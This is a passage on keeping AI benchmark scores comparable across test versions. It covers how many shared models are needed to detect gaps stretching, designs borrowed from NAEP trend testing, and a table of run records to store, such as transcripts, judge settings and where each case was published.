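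Scoring one or two systems on both the old and new versions can show whether scores have shifted overall, but not whether the gaps between models have stretched. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 23 to 31 shared systems, under favourable assumptions. These systems should cover the whole range of earlier scores and several model families. METR's overlap of recent and frontier models did so only in part.

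Kolen compares designs for NAEP and favours two that an AI evaluator could copy. The first keeps a separate trend test, with small periodic updates and common questions, so the main test is free to change. This needs little new research, but the organisation must maintain two tests. The second uses the main test for trends as well, with old and new forms overlapping whenever it changes. Changes to the main test must then be tightly constrained, and linking the forms requires extensive research and strong assumptions.

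### What to store and report

Most of the checks in the earlier sections depend on records that a team has to make at the time of the run. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a method for building coding benchmarks automatically, had not, for example, stored the code changes that its agents produced. Scoring them again meant rerunning the agents on 56 tasks, and 52 of those had results from all four models. *Benchmark Factory* also freezes the grader with each benchmark, because a different grader would require new thresholds.

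For each run, a team should keep:

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Every case, with its batch, scenario and date of first use | Finding the shared cases and calculating clustered errors |
| The seed configuration, generator and selection rule | Judging whether a new batch comes from the same source |
| Complete transcripts, tool results and starting files | Rescoring with a new judge or rubric |
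| The result on each case, including failed and missing runs | Paired comparisons and links through anchors |
| Exact model identifiers, settings, scaffold and time of the run | Looking for changes outside the cases |
| The judge, its instructions and the scoring code | Separating a change of judge from a change of model |
| Where each case has been published or sent | Choosing anchors that are unlikely to have leaked |

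A published score needs less detail, but readers should be able to tell which earlier scores it is comparable to. For the overlap example at the beginning, the team could write: "Version 2 failed 26% of batch B, which has 200 cases and shares none with batch A. Version 1 failed 27% of the same cases under the same judge and settings. The change is −1 point, with a paired standard error of 2.4." The team should also mark on the chart where batch B begins and label 19% as a linked estimate, since nobody measured it directly.
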